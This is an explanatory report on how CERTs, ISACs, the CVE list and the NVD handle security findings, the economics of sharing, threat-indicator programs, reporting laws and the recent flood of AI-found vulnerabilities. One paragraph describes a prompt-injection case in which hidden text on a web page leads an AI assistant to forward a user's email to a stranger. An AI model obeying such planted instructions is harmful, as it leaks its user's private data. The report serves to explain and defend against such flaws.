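# Institutions for Sharing AI Security Findings: Their Record, Their Failures and How to Design for Machine-Scale Discovery

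## The institutions and the path of a finding

A security finding is a report that a computer system has a flaw or is under attack, and any evidence for it. The person who makes one can rarely act on it alone. A researcher who discovers a flaw in software usually cannot repair it, because somebody else maintains the code, and the maintainer cannot install the repair, because the software runs on other people's machines. Since 1988 governments, companies and nonprofits have built institutions to get findings to the people who can act on them. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) coordinate the handling of incidents and flaws. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) let the members of one industry warn each other. Vulnerability databases give each publicly known flaw a name and a description.

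These institutions now face far more findings than their founders planned for. The main public list of software flaws gained 28,961 entries in 2023. In 2026 it had gained more than 67,000 by mid-September, with a forecast of 96,000 for the year. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) attributes the growth to AI-assisted research.

### Computer emergency response teams

On November 2, 1988, a self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet and infected about 6,000 computers. William Scherlis of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the researcher Stephen Squires spent 72 hours answering questions and coordinating the people at Berkeley and MIT who were trying to stop it. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), neither man wanted to do that again. Scherlis proposed a standing "National Computer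 Infection Action Team". On December 13, DARPA (1988) announced such a team under a different name, the Computer Emergency Response Team, with a coordination center at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

DARPA reasoned that the research world used too many kinds of computers and networks for any single organization to keep all the expertise in-house. So when something broke, the new team would mostly call and connect the right technical experts, site managers, industry contacts and officials rather than fix the problem itself. It would also be the focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws from the start, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. DARPA meant the team as a prototype for others, and many countries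 now have a similar national team, such as Japan's JPCERT/CC.

### Information sharing and analysis centers

Ten years later the US government was worried about power, banking, water and telecommunications, which private companies largely own and which had come to depend on networked computers. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), which President Clinton signed on May 22, told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners to create a single information sharing and analysis center for the whole private sector. It would be a "clearinghouse" within and among industries, and its members would decide how it worked. The directive offered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model, with deep technical expertise and no role in regulation or law enforcement. That last condition was probably included because a company that has just suffered a break-in is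 reluctant to tell its regulator.

In practice each industry built its own information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The first appeared in 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Infrastructure owners and operators set them up, typically as nonprofits, and most take incident reports and send out warnings around the clock.

The 1998 directive also ordered studies of the liability companies might face for sharing information, other possible legal obstacles to sharing, and the effect of classification on "useful dissemination". Those problems were slow to go away. Congress took until 2015, for example, to pass a law protecting companies that share threat information.

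### CVE and the National Vulnerability Database

At the start of 1999, the makers of security tools and databases had no common names for flaws. Anyone who ran two scanners had to work out by hand whether both had reported the same flaw. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a nonprofit that operates research centers for the US government, proposed a shared list at a workshop that January. The list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*.

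At first, a CVE record held only an identifier, a brief description and a reference to further information. That was enough for its purpose, which the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) defines as letting people or tools refer to a vulnerability "and know they are talking about the same thing". The early identifier format allowed for at most 9,999 flaws a year.

MITRE originally wrote every description, and by the mid-2010s it could not keep up. In October 2016 the program changed its rules so that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) would publish their own records, to move the work to whoever knew the product best. A CNA is an organization that may issue identifiers within a stated scope, often a software company covering its own products. By September 2024 these organizations wrote 84% of new records, and the program's backstop bodies, which cover whatever falls outside every other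 CNA's scope, wrote the rest. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 510 CNAs from 42 countries in 2026. MITRE still runs the program. The program's sole sponsor is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program*.

A bare CVE record has no severity rating for administrators and no standard list of affected products for scanners to match. The US standards agency NIST had run a catalogue called ICAT since 1999, but updated it only every three or four weeks. Peter Mell of NIST said in Route Fifty's *NIST relaunches database of IT vulnerabilities* (2005), "For a vulnerability database, it's just rotten." In 2005 NIST replaced ICAT with the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which checked for new CVE records every few minutes, and NIST's scientists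 analyzed them within hours. NIST (2013) dates the NVD to 2005, though another NIST page dates it back to ICAT.

The information NIST adds to a record is called enrichment. NIST's *General Information* (2022) lists a severity score, the type of weakness, and a machine-readable statement of which products the flaw affects. NIST's staff work from the description, the references and any other public information they can find, and do not test anything themselves, so a record with little detail tends to get little enrichment. In April 2026, facing a backlog it could not clear, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record.

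### Vulnerabilities and indicators

Thinking of shared security information as two flows is more useful than treating it as a single category, as the 1998 directive did with "vulnerabilities, threats, intrusions and anomalies".

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product. It exists whether or not anyone is attacking, it is the same in every copy of the affected version, and somebody can usually repair it. Until a repair exists, information about the vulnerability helps attackers at least as much as defenders, so it should be kept secret at first and published afterwards. CERT/CC, CVE and the NVD mostly handle this kind of information.

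An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as the internet address an intruder connected from or the signature of a malicious file. Recipients can't repair an indicator, so they block the address or search their logs for it, which works until the attacker moves to another address, perhaps the same day. Indicators are a large part of what ISACs exist to share.

Sharing of vulnerabilities and sharing of indicators go wrong in different ways. News of a vulnerability can leak before the fix is ready, or sit in a queue. A vulnerability record that arrives a month late is still useful, although machines were exposed for that month, but an indicator that arrives a month late may be worthless. Researchers who find vulnerabilities often want credit, while an indicator usually comes from a victim, who has to admit to somebody that an attack took place.

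The channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities and attacks overlap. ISACs forward vulnerability notices, and CERT/CC may publish a flaw early if there is evidence that attackers are already using it.

### Two kinds of AI security finding

An AI-found flaw is a vulnerability that an AI model discovers in ordinary software. Suppose a model reads the source code of an image library and finds that a malformed file will make the library overwrite memory it should not touch. Like any other flaw, this one then needs a maintainer, a patch and a CVE record. The trouble comes from the number of such flaws and the speed at which they can be found and exploited. ENISA warns that the most capable models are shortening the time from discovery to attack. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-found flaws.

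A flaw in an AI system is a weakness of a model or of a product built on one. For example, someone hides a line of text in a web page telling any AI assistant that reads it to forward the user's email to a stranger. When a user asks for a summary of the page, the assistant forwards the email. There may be no faulty code to correct, and assistants from several companies may do the same thing. CERTs and CVE developed around products with version numbers and patches, so flaws in AI systems fit them awkwardly.

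### One flaw, from discovery to patch

The library in this example, Tarn, is invented. It is free code that opens image files. Two volunteers maintain it, and a few thousand commercial products include it, among them a console that a small water utility uses to monitor its pumps.

A researcher runs an AI model over Tarn's source code and finds that Tarn reserves memory based on the size an image file declares, without checking that size against the file's contents. A file with a false size makes Tarn write past the end of that memory, which a skilled attacker could use to run their own code on the machine. The model also produces a test file that crashes Tarn. If the researcher puts the finding aside to look for more bugs, nobody is any safer, because an attacker may find the same flaw, quite possibly with the same model.

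She needs somewhere to send the report. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by CISA with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, recommends that software makers publish a contact in a small standard file on their website. It advises against using customer-support channels, where staff may overlook a report or disclose it by accident. Tarn has only a public bug tracker, and posting there would reveal the flaw to everyone. The volunteers do not answer her emails, so she fills in CERT/CC's reporting form. Reports that get no further than this step are hard to detect, because only the reporter knows about them.

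CERT/CC's analysts now try to verify the claim and decide whether to take the case. They can decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or because they lack time, and the researcher then has to go back to chasing the volunteers herself. In this case the test file works and they accept the report. A flood of reports does the most harm at this stage, because a wrong report can look like a right one until someone has spent hours on it. While Tarn's report waits, the people who could fix the flaw may not know it exists.

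Next CERT/CC contacts the volunteers in private and sets a date for publication, normally 45 days off. (The period starts at the first attempt at contact in its guide, but at the initial report in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.) Until then the few parties who know are under an embargo and keep quiet. The volunteers write a patch, and CERT/CC helps to test it and to warn companies that build Tarn into their products, including the console's maker, so that they can prepare. Each extra party makes a leak more likely, as CISA's guide points out. If the volunteers never reply, CERT/CC tries to alert those companies, sends a last reminder and publishes anyway, so attackers and defenders learn of an unpatched flaw on the same day. CERT/CC defends the deadline by arguing that, without responsible disclosure, finders often feel they must go public themselves to force a repair.

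The flaw also needs an identifier. Tarn's maintainers can't issue one themselves because they are not a CNA, so CERT/CC does. It also sends them and the researcher a draft of the advisory a week or two before the publication date. (A finder working without CERT/CC can ask MITRE for an identifier if the maintainer refuses to request one or cannot be reached.) On the publication date, the patch and the advisory come out and the record goes to the CVE List. If the volunteers had instead included the repair in a routine release without mentioning the flaw, it would have been what the guidance calls a silent fix. Users are much less likely to install a silent fix because they don't know it is urgent. Without an identifier, the customers' tools and suppliers would also use several names for the same flaw, as they did in 1999.

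The NVD picks up the record automatically. If Tarn meets NIST's criteria, an analyst adds the severity score, the weakness type and the affected versions. Since June 2024 CISA has also added some of this data to records that meet certain threat criteria. If nobody adds the data, the water utility's scanner may have nothing to match against its list of installed software, and so report no problem. Even a complete entry may not be enough, because the utility's list names the console, not Tarn. Somebody, most likely the console's maker, has to announce that the console contains Tarn.

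That is partly why an alert from a body the utility already knows is useful. WaterISAC, the ISAC for water utilities, sends short notices labelled to show how widely members may share them. *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) went out the day after the guidance did, with a summary at the top. An alert about Tarn would list the consoles that contain it. If another member had already seen an attack, the alert could also include the attacker's address, which the utility could block while it waited for a new version of the console. Without an alert, a small utility has to find one record among tens of thousands.

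Finally, the console's maker ships an update and someone at the utility installs it. In the table of roles in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, only the deployer, meaning whoever runs the software, acts in this last phase. None of the institutions can install the update for the utility. Delay is more dangerous now than before publication, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of Tarn and see exactly where the flaw was. In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly while lower-risk ones wait. That directive does not cover a local water utility, which has to decide for itself when it can take the console offline.

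## Why members share less than they receive

Suppose attackers get into the water utility's console before anyone there installs the update. The utility now has information that every other utility with the same console would want, such as the address the attackers connected from. But someone has to find it in the logs, remove any customer data, check with a lawyer and write it up. The utility pays for that work, and other utilities benefit. Economists call this a public-goods problem. It tends to produce free riding, where members use what others share but contribute little or nothing.

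### An example with 20 members

Suppose that in a group of 20, sharing a finding costs the member who has it $10,000 and is worth $2,000 to each of the other 19. The others gain $38,000 in total, so the group comes out $28,000 ahead, but the member who shared is $10,000 worse off.

Suppose every member comes across one such finding a month. If they all share, each receives findings worth $38,000 and spends $10,000, for a net gain of $28,000. A member who keeps quiet while the others share still gets the full $38,000. Keeping quiet saves a member $10,000 whatever the others do, so if all members consider only the money, nobody shares and nobody gains anything.

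This can change when members deal with each other repeatedly. If the others cut off anyone who stops sharing, a member who goes quiet gains an extra $10,000 once and then loses $28,000 in every later month. Sharing is then the better choice as long as the group has more than about a 26% chance (10,000 divided by 38,000) of continuing each month. The others don't have to notice silence every time. If the group has a 90% chance of continuing each month, a 4% monthly chance of noticing is enough.

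Exclusion is hard to enforce in practice because a member with nothing to report looks the same as one who is withholding a finding. The threat of exclusion also only works once enough members are sharing, so it can sustain an active group but can't start one. If each finding is worth $2,000, at least six others have to be sharing before access is worth more than the $10,000 it costs to contribute.

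### Two economic models

A firm may have a reason to hold back even when sharing costs it nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed this with a model of two firms. Each firm has one set of data to protect, loses a fixed amount L if someone breaches it, and chooses how much to spend on security, x. Each also shares a fraction θ, between 0 and 1, of what its spending has produced. Firm 1's chance of a breach, P₁, falls with its own spending and with whatever reaches it from firm 2, in both cases with diminishing returns. Firm 1 therefore picks x₁ to minimize its expected total cost:

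P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

The two firms in this model don't compete, and neither gains or loses anything when the other suffers a breach. Gordon and colleagues left rivalry out on purpose because it would be an obvious reason not to share, and they were looking for less obvious ones.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of information from the partner is as good as a dollar of the firm's own spending. For example, if two firms that would each spend $300,000 alone must share half of their information with each other, each cuts its spending to $200,000, because it gets another $100,000 worth from its partner. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less.

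If the first firm stops sharing, the second gets nothing from it and goes back to spending $300,000. Half of that still reaches the first firm, which can cut its own spending to $150,000, saving $50,000 by not sharing. The second firm now spends $300,000 whether it shares or not, so it has no particular reason to continue. Gordon and colleagues concluded that when firms choose for themselves, neither shares anything.

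Compulsory sharing always lowers each firm's total expected cost in the model, but it does not always make firms more secure. In one example, a firm that starts receiving information cuts its own security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm accepts this because it saves more than the extra risk costs it, but a government that wants safer power stations might not. Even with compulsory sharing, each firm ignores the benefit of its security spending to its partner, so both spend less than would be best for the two of them together.

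Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the losses other members actually suffer, and paying it a fixed sum equal to the losses those members would be expected to suffer if everyone behaved ideally. Each member would then care about other members' breaches as much as its own. But to set these payments, an ISAC would have to know what every breach cost and how each member's risk responds to spending, which seems impossible outside a model. Gordon and colleagues also suggest regulation, subsidized insurance, and subsidies tied to how much a member shares, and warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches.

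*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more optimistic result by including customers. In its model, two firms that sell similar products decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a firm, because news of a breach may leak and drive customers away. But customers also trust a firm more if its competitor is pooling knowledge with it, a benefit that Gordon and colleagues left out. So when one firm shares, demand for its rival's product rises and the rival can raise its price. The first firm then faces less price competition and can charge more too.

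Firms in this model share some of their information, but never all of it. When one firm shares or invests more, the other does more of both. Larger firms share more. So do firms whose products compete more closely, because they have the most to gain from softer price competition. Both firms also share more if one of them commits first.

The two papers differ on whether information from a partner replaces a firm's own spending or encourages more of it. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference to their assumption about customers. If sharing puts customers off on balance, firms in their model share nothing. If the cost of security grows with a firm's sales, the incentive to share weakens and the results move back toward free riding. In both papers, firms left alone share less than would be best for everyone.

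The optimistic model probably suits companies that sell security products to large corporations, which is one of Gal-Or and Ghose's examples. It doesn't suit a water utility, whose customers can't switch to another supplier, because in Gal-Or and Ghose's equations a firm whose product has no substitute gains nothing by sharing. Both papers end with a call for data on what the members of real sharing bodies do.

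### Automated Indicator Sharing

The best public data come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free US government service that federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign governments can use to send each other machine-readable indicators. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, launched AIS in March 2016 to carry out the 2015 sharing law. The department's inspector general (DHS OIG) has reviewed it every couple of years since.

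The figures below are from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), except for the 2016 volume, which is from the office's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | almost 180,000 |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
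| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The reported volumes are less reliable than they look. CISA keeps separate collections for federal and other users, and its totals for at least 2017 and 2018 add the collections together, so an indicator that went to both groups counts twice. The inspectors could not confirm CISA's numbers for 2019 and 2020. According to DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), in 2018 CISA shut down the dashboard that produced such counts because it lacked staff, and its employees had to ask a contractor to query the database.

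Almost everyone in AIS was there to receive. Only 2 of the 188 participants shared any indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The White House had urged federal agencies in January 2016 to share through AIS, and 33 federal participants had joined by 2017, so at least 31 of those contributed nothing that year. (Organizations can also contribute through an ISAC or a commercial service, so nine contributors may stand for rather more than nine organizations.)

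With so few contributors, the volume of indicators depended on one or two of them. Participation halved between 2020 and 2021, yet volume fell by less than a fifth. In 2022 a federal agency that had been supplying about 9 million indicators stopped, which accounts for nearly all of that year's drop. Volume fell 93% from 2020 to 2022. The recovery in 2024 also came from a single source, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been at most about 2.3 million.

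FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the inspectors blamed a lack of outreach for the decline in contributions up to 2022, while CISA attributed part of it to the agency that had stopped sharing. The Record reports that the inspectors also criticized CISA for lacking information on the program's spending. Staffing had been a problem for years. In 2017 and 2018 nobody worked on AIS full time, and its manager went from spending half her time on it to spending a fifth.

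DHS OIG's 2022 review describes smaller agencies and companies that could email a report of an attack but had no staff to convert it into the format AIS required. Some federal agencies were willing to share with American companies but worried about foreign participants in AIS. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, calls several of the barriers to sharing under the 2015 law long-standing.

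The data was poor, at least in the earlier reviews. Of 17 participants the inspectors asked for the 2020 review, 11 said the indicators came with too little background to act on, and 5 called the service effective or helpful. Two years later, participants complained of false alarms, including alerts about addresses that turned out to be harmless. A recipient who blocks such an address may cut off a legitimate service. DHS OIG argued in 2020 that the shortage of contributors was the main obstacle to better data, but poor data may also give members little reason to put effort in.

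The most recent assessments are more favorable. Participants told inspectors for the 2025 review that AIS was useful and effective, but only 10 of the 135 approached gave any feedback, and none of the 10 were federal. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which the intelligence community's inspector general compiled with six departments' inspectors, found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. However, those inspectors were mostly checking whether agencies had met the law's requirements, and the improvement is consistent with the arrival of one very productive platform.

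AIS looks a lot like the gloomy prediction of Gordon and colleagues, but it isn't a clean test of it. A participant that lacks the staff to convert a file isn't necessarily free riding, and if the indicators are mostly junk, the group gains nothing from more of them. AIS does count against the hope that others will share once somebody goes first. CISA sent out more than 5.4 million indicators in 2017 and 2018, but the number of contributors rose only from two to nine.

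### Who contributes inside an ISAC

The public evidence on ISACs themselves is older and thinner. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey that asked companies whom they notified after a security incident. About 48% answered "no one", and fewer than 10% said an ISAC. Many of the companies may not have belonged to an ISAC, so the survey doesn't show how often members contributed, but Gordon and colleagues took the result as a sign that members shared little. They also pointed out that members had no incentive to report fully, and that doing so could help a competitor or damage their own reputation.

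Gal-Or and Ghose reported mixed participation two years later, and some industries still had no fully established ISAC. InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and businesses, had grown from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 in February 2003. Such growth doesn't necessarily indicate success, because AIS also more than doubled its membership in its first two years, when hardly anyone was contributing.

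If ISACs resemble AIS, most of their material comes from a few large members with automated systems. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, bigger firms also share more, because a firm with more sales gains more from investing in security. The simpler explanation is that a big company already employs someone who can write the report. A finding is worth the same to other members whoever sends it, so the danger of relying on a few big contributors is that one of them leaves, as happened in 2022.

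### Access in return for contributions

An ISAC could require members to contribute findings if they want to keep receiving them. In the example, the $10,000 a member loses by sharing would then buy it $38,000 worth of findings. But a member can meet a quota with worthless findings, and AI has made plausible ones very easy to produce. The rule may also shut out honest members who have nothing to offer. A utility with no security staff can be under attack for months without noticing, and it would lose access to the warnings it needs most.

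There is a good case for protecting passive members anyway. One more reader doesn't use up a finding, so excluding a passive member from the example group costs that member $38,000 a month and benefits the other 19 only if the threat of exclusion persuades someone to share who otherwise wouldn't. The people who drink the utility's water also benefit from its security, and they have no say in whether it contributes. An attacker who gets into a small company may then attack its customers or suppliers, some of whom may also be members.

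Passive members do have drawbacks, because each extra recipient could leak information and some contributors share less as the audience grows. That is a reason to limit who sees the most sensitive details, but not to keep a warning about a water console from a water utility. Cutting off passive members seems like a mistake for an ISAC that exists to protect a public service.

It is probably better to ask members for money than to set them a quota. In the example, if each of the 19 recipients pays about $527 per finding, the sharer recovers the full $10,000 and every recipient is still more than $1,470 ahead. This is close to the subsidy for sharing that Gordon and colleagues suggested, with members funding it. Someone would have to check each finding before payment, or the ISAC would buy the same worthless findings that a quota attracts.

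### Making it cheaper to share

Anonymous submission removes one reason not to share, the embarrassment of admitting to a breach. AIS already offers something like it, since CISA needs a company's consent before telling other federal agencies who sent an indicator. Even so, hardly anyone contributed, which suggests that embarrassment was not the main obstacle, or at least not the only one. Anonymity doesn't reduce the hours of work, and it doesn't protect a victim whose identity is clear from the content, as it might be in a detailed account of an attack on an unusual plant. Recipients also find it harder to judge a report when they don't know who wrote it. An ISAC can reduce some of these problems by checking the sender's identity and keeping it confidential, which would also let it track who contributes.

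Fear of lawsuits also discourages members from sharing. The 2015 sharing law reduces this fear by protecting companies that share. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators want Congress to renew the law for another ten years.

Small groups of people who know each other can share findings by phone, and they soon notice who never calls. But in a group of five, a finding that costs $10,000 to share is worth only $8,000 in total to the other four, so sharing it is a loss even for the group as a whole. Sharing in a small group makes sense if trust brings the cost well below $10,000, or if the members have so much in common that each finding is worth more to them. Gordon and colleagues accepted that personal contacts were useful but left them out of their analysis as "unpredictable and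 ephemeral". A small utility also has to know a member before it can join.

US agencies have been setting up narrower channels. The Treasury Department did not use AIS to receive indicators in 2023 and 2024. According to IC OIG, Treasury launched its own feed in May 2024, with data chosen for financial institutions. The military's Cyber Command has a separate partnership with private companies.

Automation may be the most promising way to reduce the effort of sharing, because nobody has to decide to share each time. The Department of Energy runs a program that places devices at the edge of participating networks to collect indicators and pass them on. The platform behind the 2024 surge in AIS works similarly, forwarding indicators as its customers contribute data. That one participant increased the volume more than years of recruiting had. It is much less clear whether it improved the quality,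 and automation suits indicators better than vulnerabilities, which usually need someone to explain them.

### Legal duties to report

Governments can also make reporting compulsory. In Gordon and colleagues' model, this leaves every firm better off, but they assumed that enforcement was free and that the information went straight to the other firm. The federal agencies that ignored AIS in 2017 show that an instruction achieves little when ignoring it has no consequences.

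The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has penalties for failing to report. Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident affecting a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

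The reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA. The national team normally forwards them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but it can delay this for security reasons. Manufacturers must also tell affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

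If the maker of the water utility's console sells in Europe, keeping quiet about an exploited flaw could now cost it much more than reporting it. The volunteers who maintain Tarn, the image library inside the console, are not manufacturers under the act. But from December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component such as Tarn will have to tell whoever maintains it. The reporting rules are less than three months old, so it is too early to judge how well companies comply.

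The United States is further behind. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties won't apply until CISA issues a final rule, and CISA has already missed the date Congress set. The law covers infrastructure operators, whereas the EU's reporting rules cover product makers. Operators will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The review was still going on in November, when Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that CISA had expanded its existing form to collect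 more detail on attackers' methods.

Part of the difficulty is that infrastructure companies already report to other agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may owe reports on one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing ones. If it doesn't fit, staff will have to fill in forms during an attack instead of working to stop it.

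Even if everyone complies, mandatory reporting only gets the information to the government. Other water utilities benefit only if CISA turns the report into a warning and sends it out while it is still useful, and AIS is not an encouraging precedent. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a problem may tempt some companies not to look very hard. Both laws also leave a good deal out. A company usually doesn't have to report an attack it blocks before it does any harm, and a manufacturer usually doesn't have to report an unexploited flaw that its AI model finds in its own product.

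## Receiving and checking reports

ISACs struggle to get their members to share findings, while the people who receive vulnerability reports now get too many. Since April 2026, AI companies have been finding thousands of flaws in other people's software.

### The volume of new flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) has the broadest measurements, comparing vulnerability disclosures with known attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. New CVE records rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. By November 9 the year's total was 93,450, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The total has almost certainly passed the 96,000 that forecasters expected for the whole year.

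The timing suggests that AI had a lot to do with this. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organizations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before April, when the AI company Anthropic gave selected partners its model Claude Mythos Preview. But AI doesn't explain all of it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, published many of the new records.

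Google's analysts also identified the flaws that AI had probably discovered, and *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) compares them with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own code on the machine from elsewhere, compared with 26% of the others. On Google's risk scale, 39% of AI-found flaws were low risk and 58% medium, compared with 69% and 28% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group rated above medium, so AI was finding a smaller share of low-risk flaws but not a larger share of the most dangerous ones.

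The analysts think the difference arises largely because research programs tend to use their agents on infrastructure and other sensitive code. The labels are also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE identifier.

Attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. Google saw attacks on 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. The number of exploited flaws is growing, though. Google counted 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month. The number that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 to 75 over the same periods. These figures cover only the attacks that Google knows about.

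Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, so about four of the seven extra exploited flaws a month already had a patch. Google's analysts suggest that attackers may be using AI to automate comparing old and new versions. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) told Congress in June that Google had confirmed only one case of attackers developing a zero-day exploit with AI, though she expected there were others.

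Attackers can exploit a flaw within days of its publication. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure. By the seventh day, five more groups were doing the same. One flaw in several hundred will matter this much, and it may not stand out to the people receiving the reports.

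### Candidates, confirmed flaws and patches

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws using the model Mythos Preview, began in April with about 50 partners scanning their own code. Anthropic scans open-source software. At the launch, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Large totals like this usually count candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. The figures below, from Anthropic (2026), cover open-source software up to November 2.

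| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about one candidate in six and confirmed 94% of those. The rate may differ for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes the candidates that look most serious. The 94% also includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had reached maintainers through the reviewed route, which Anthropic attributes partly to a lack of capacity.

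About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch, up from 6% in May, when the same dashboard listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by late May, about 60% of that early group would still be unpatched. The true share may be lower, because some of the early reports were probably duplicates and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. "Patched" means only that the project has released a fix, which users may not have installed.

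Nearly all of these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" because almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic would not release details. A public ledger meets part of this objection. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. But about 30,000 candidates are not in the ledger.

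VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. It counts 217 fixes, the number of ledger entries labeled "fixed", while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Two in 442 is about twice the rate that Google found for all flaws, but two cases are too few to show either that Anthropic exaggerated or that these flaws are attacked more often than others.

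Companies that scan their own code have fixed vulnerabilities faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were mostly fixing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer who first has to receive and understand a stranger's report.

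Finding flaws has become cheap. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a run that validated 948 flaws in Linux and generated a patch for each. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine take more control of it. The run cost $1.2 million in model usage, or less than $1,300 per flaw including the patch, but a maintainer still has to decide whether each patch is right.

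### What a coordinator does with a report

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can take over when a maintainer can't be reached or a flaw affects several companies. It first receives and acknowledges the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms for reporting flaws in AI systems. CERT/CC's form, which takes reports about any system, was one of only three that allow anonymity. It has 23 to 29 fields, 13 of them compulsory, while OpenAI's security form has seven, four of them compulsory. A long form gives the analyst more information but discourages some finders. It probably used to discourage people with nothing to report as well, but an AI model can fill in a long form as easily as a short one.

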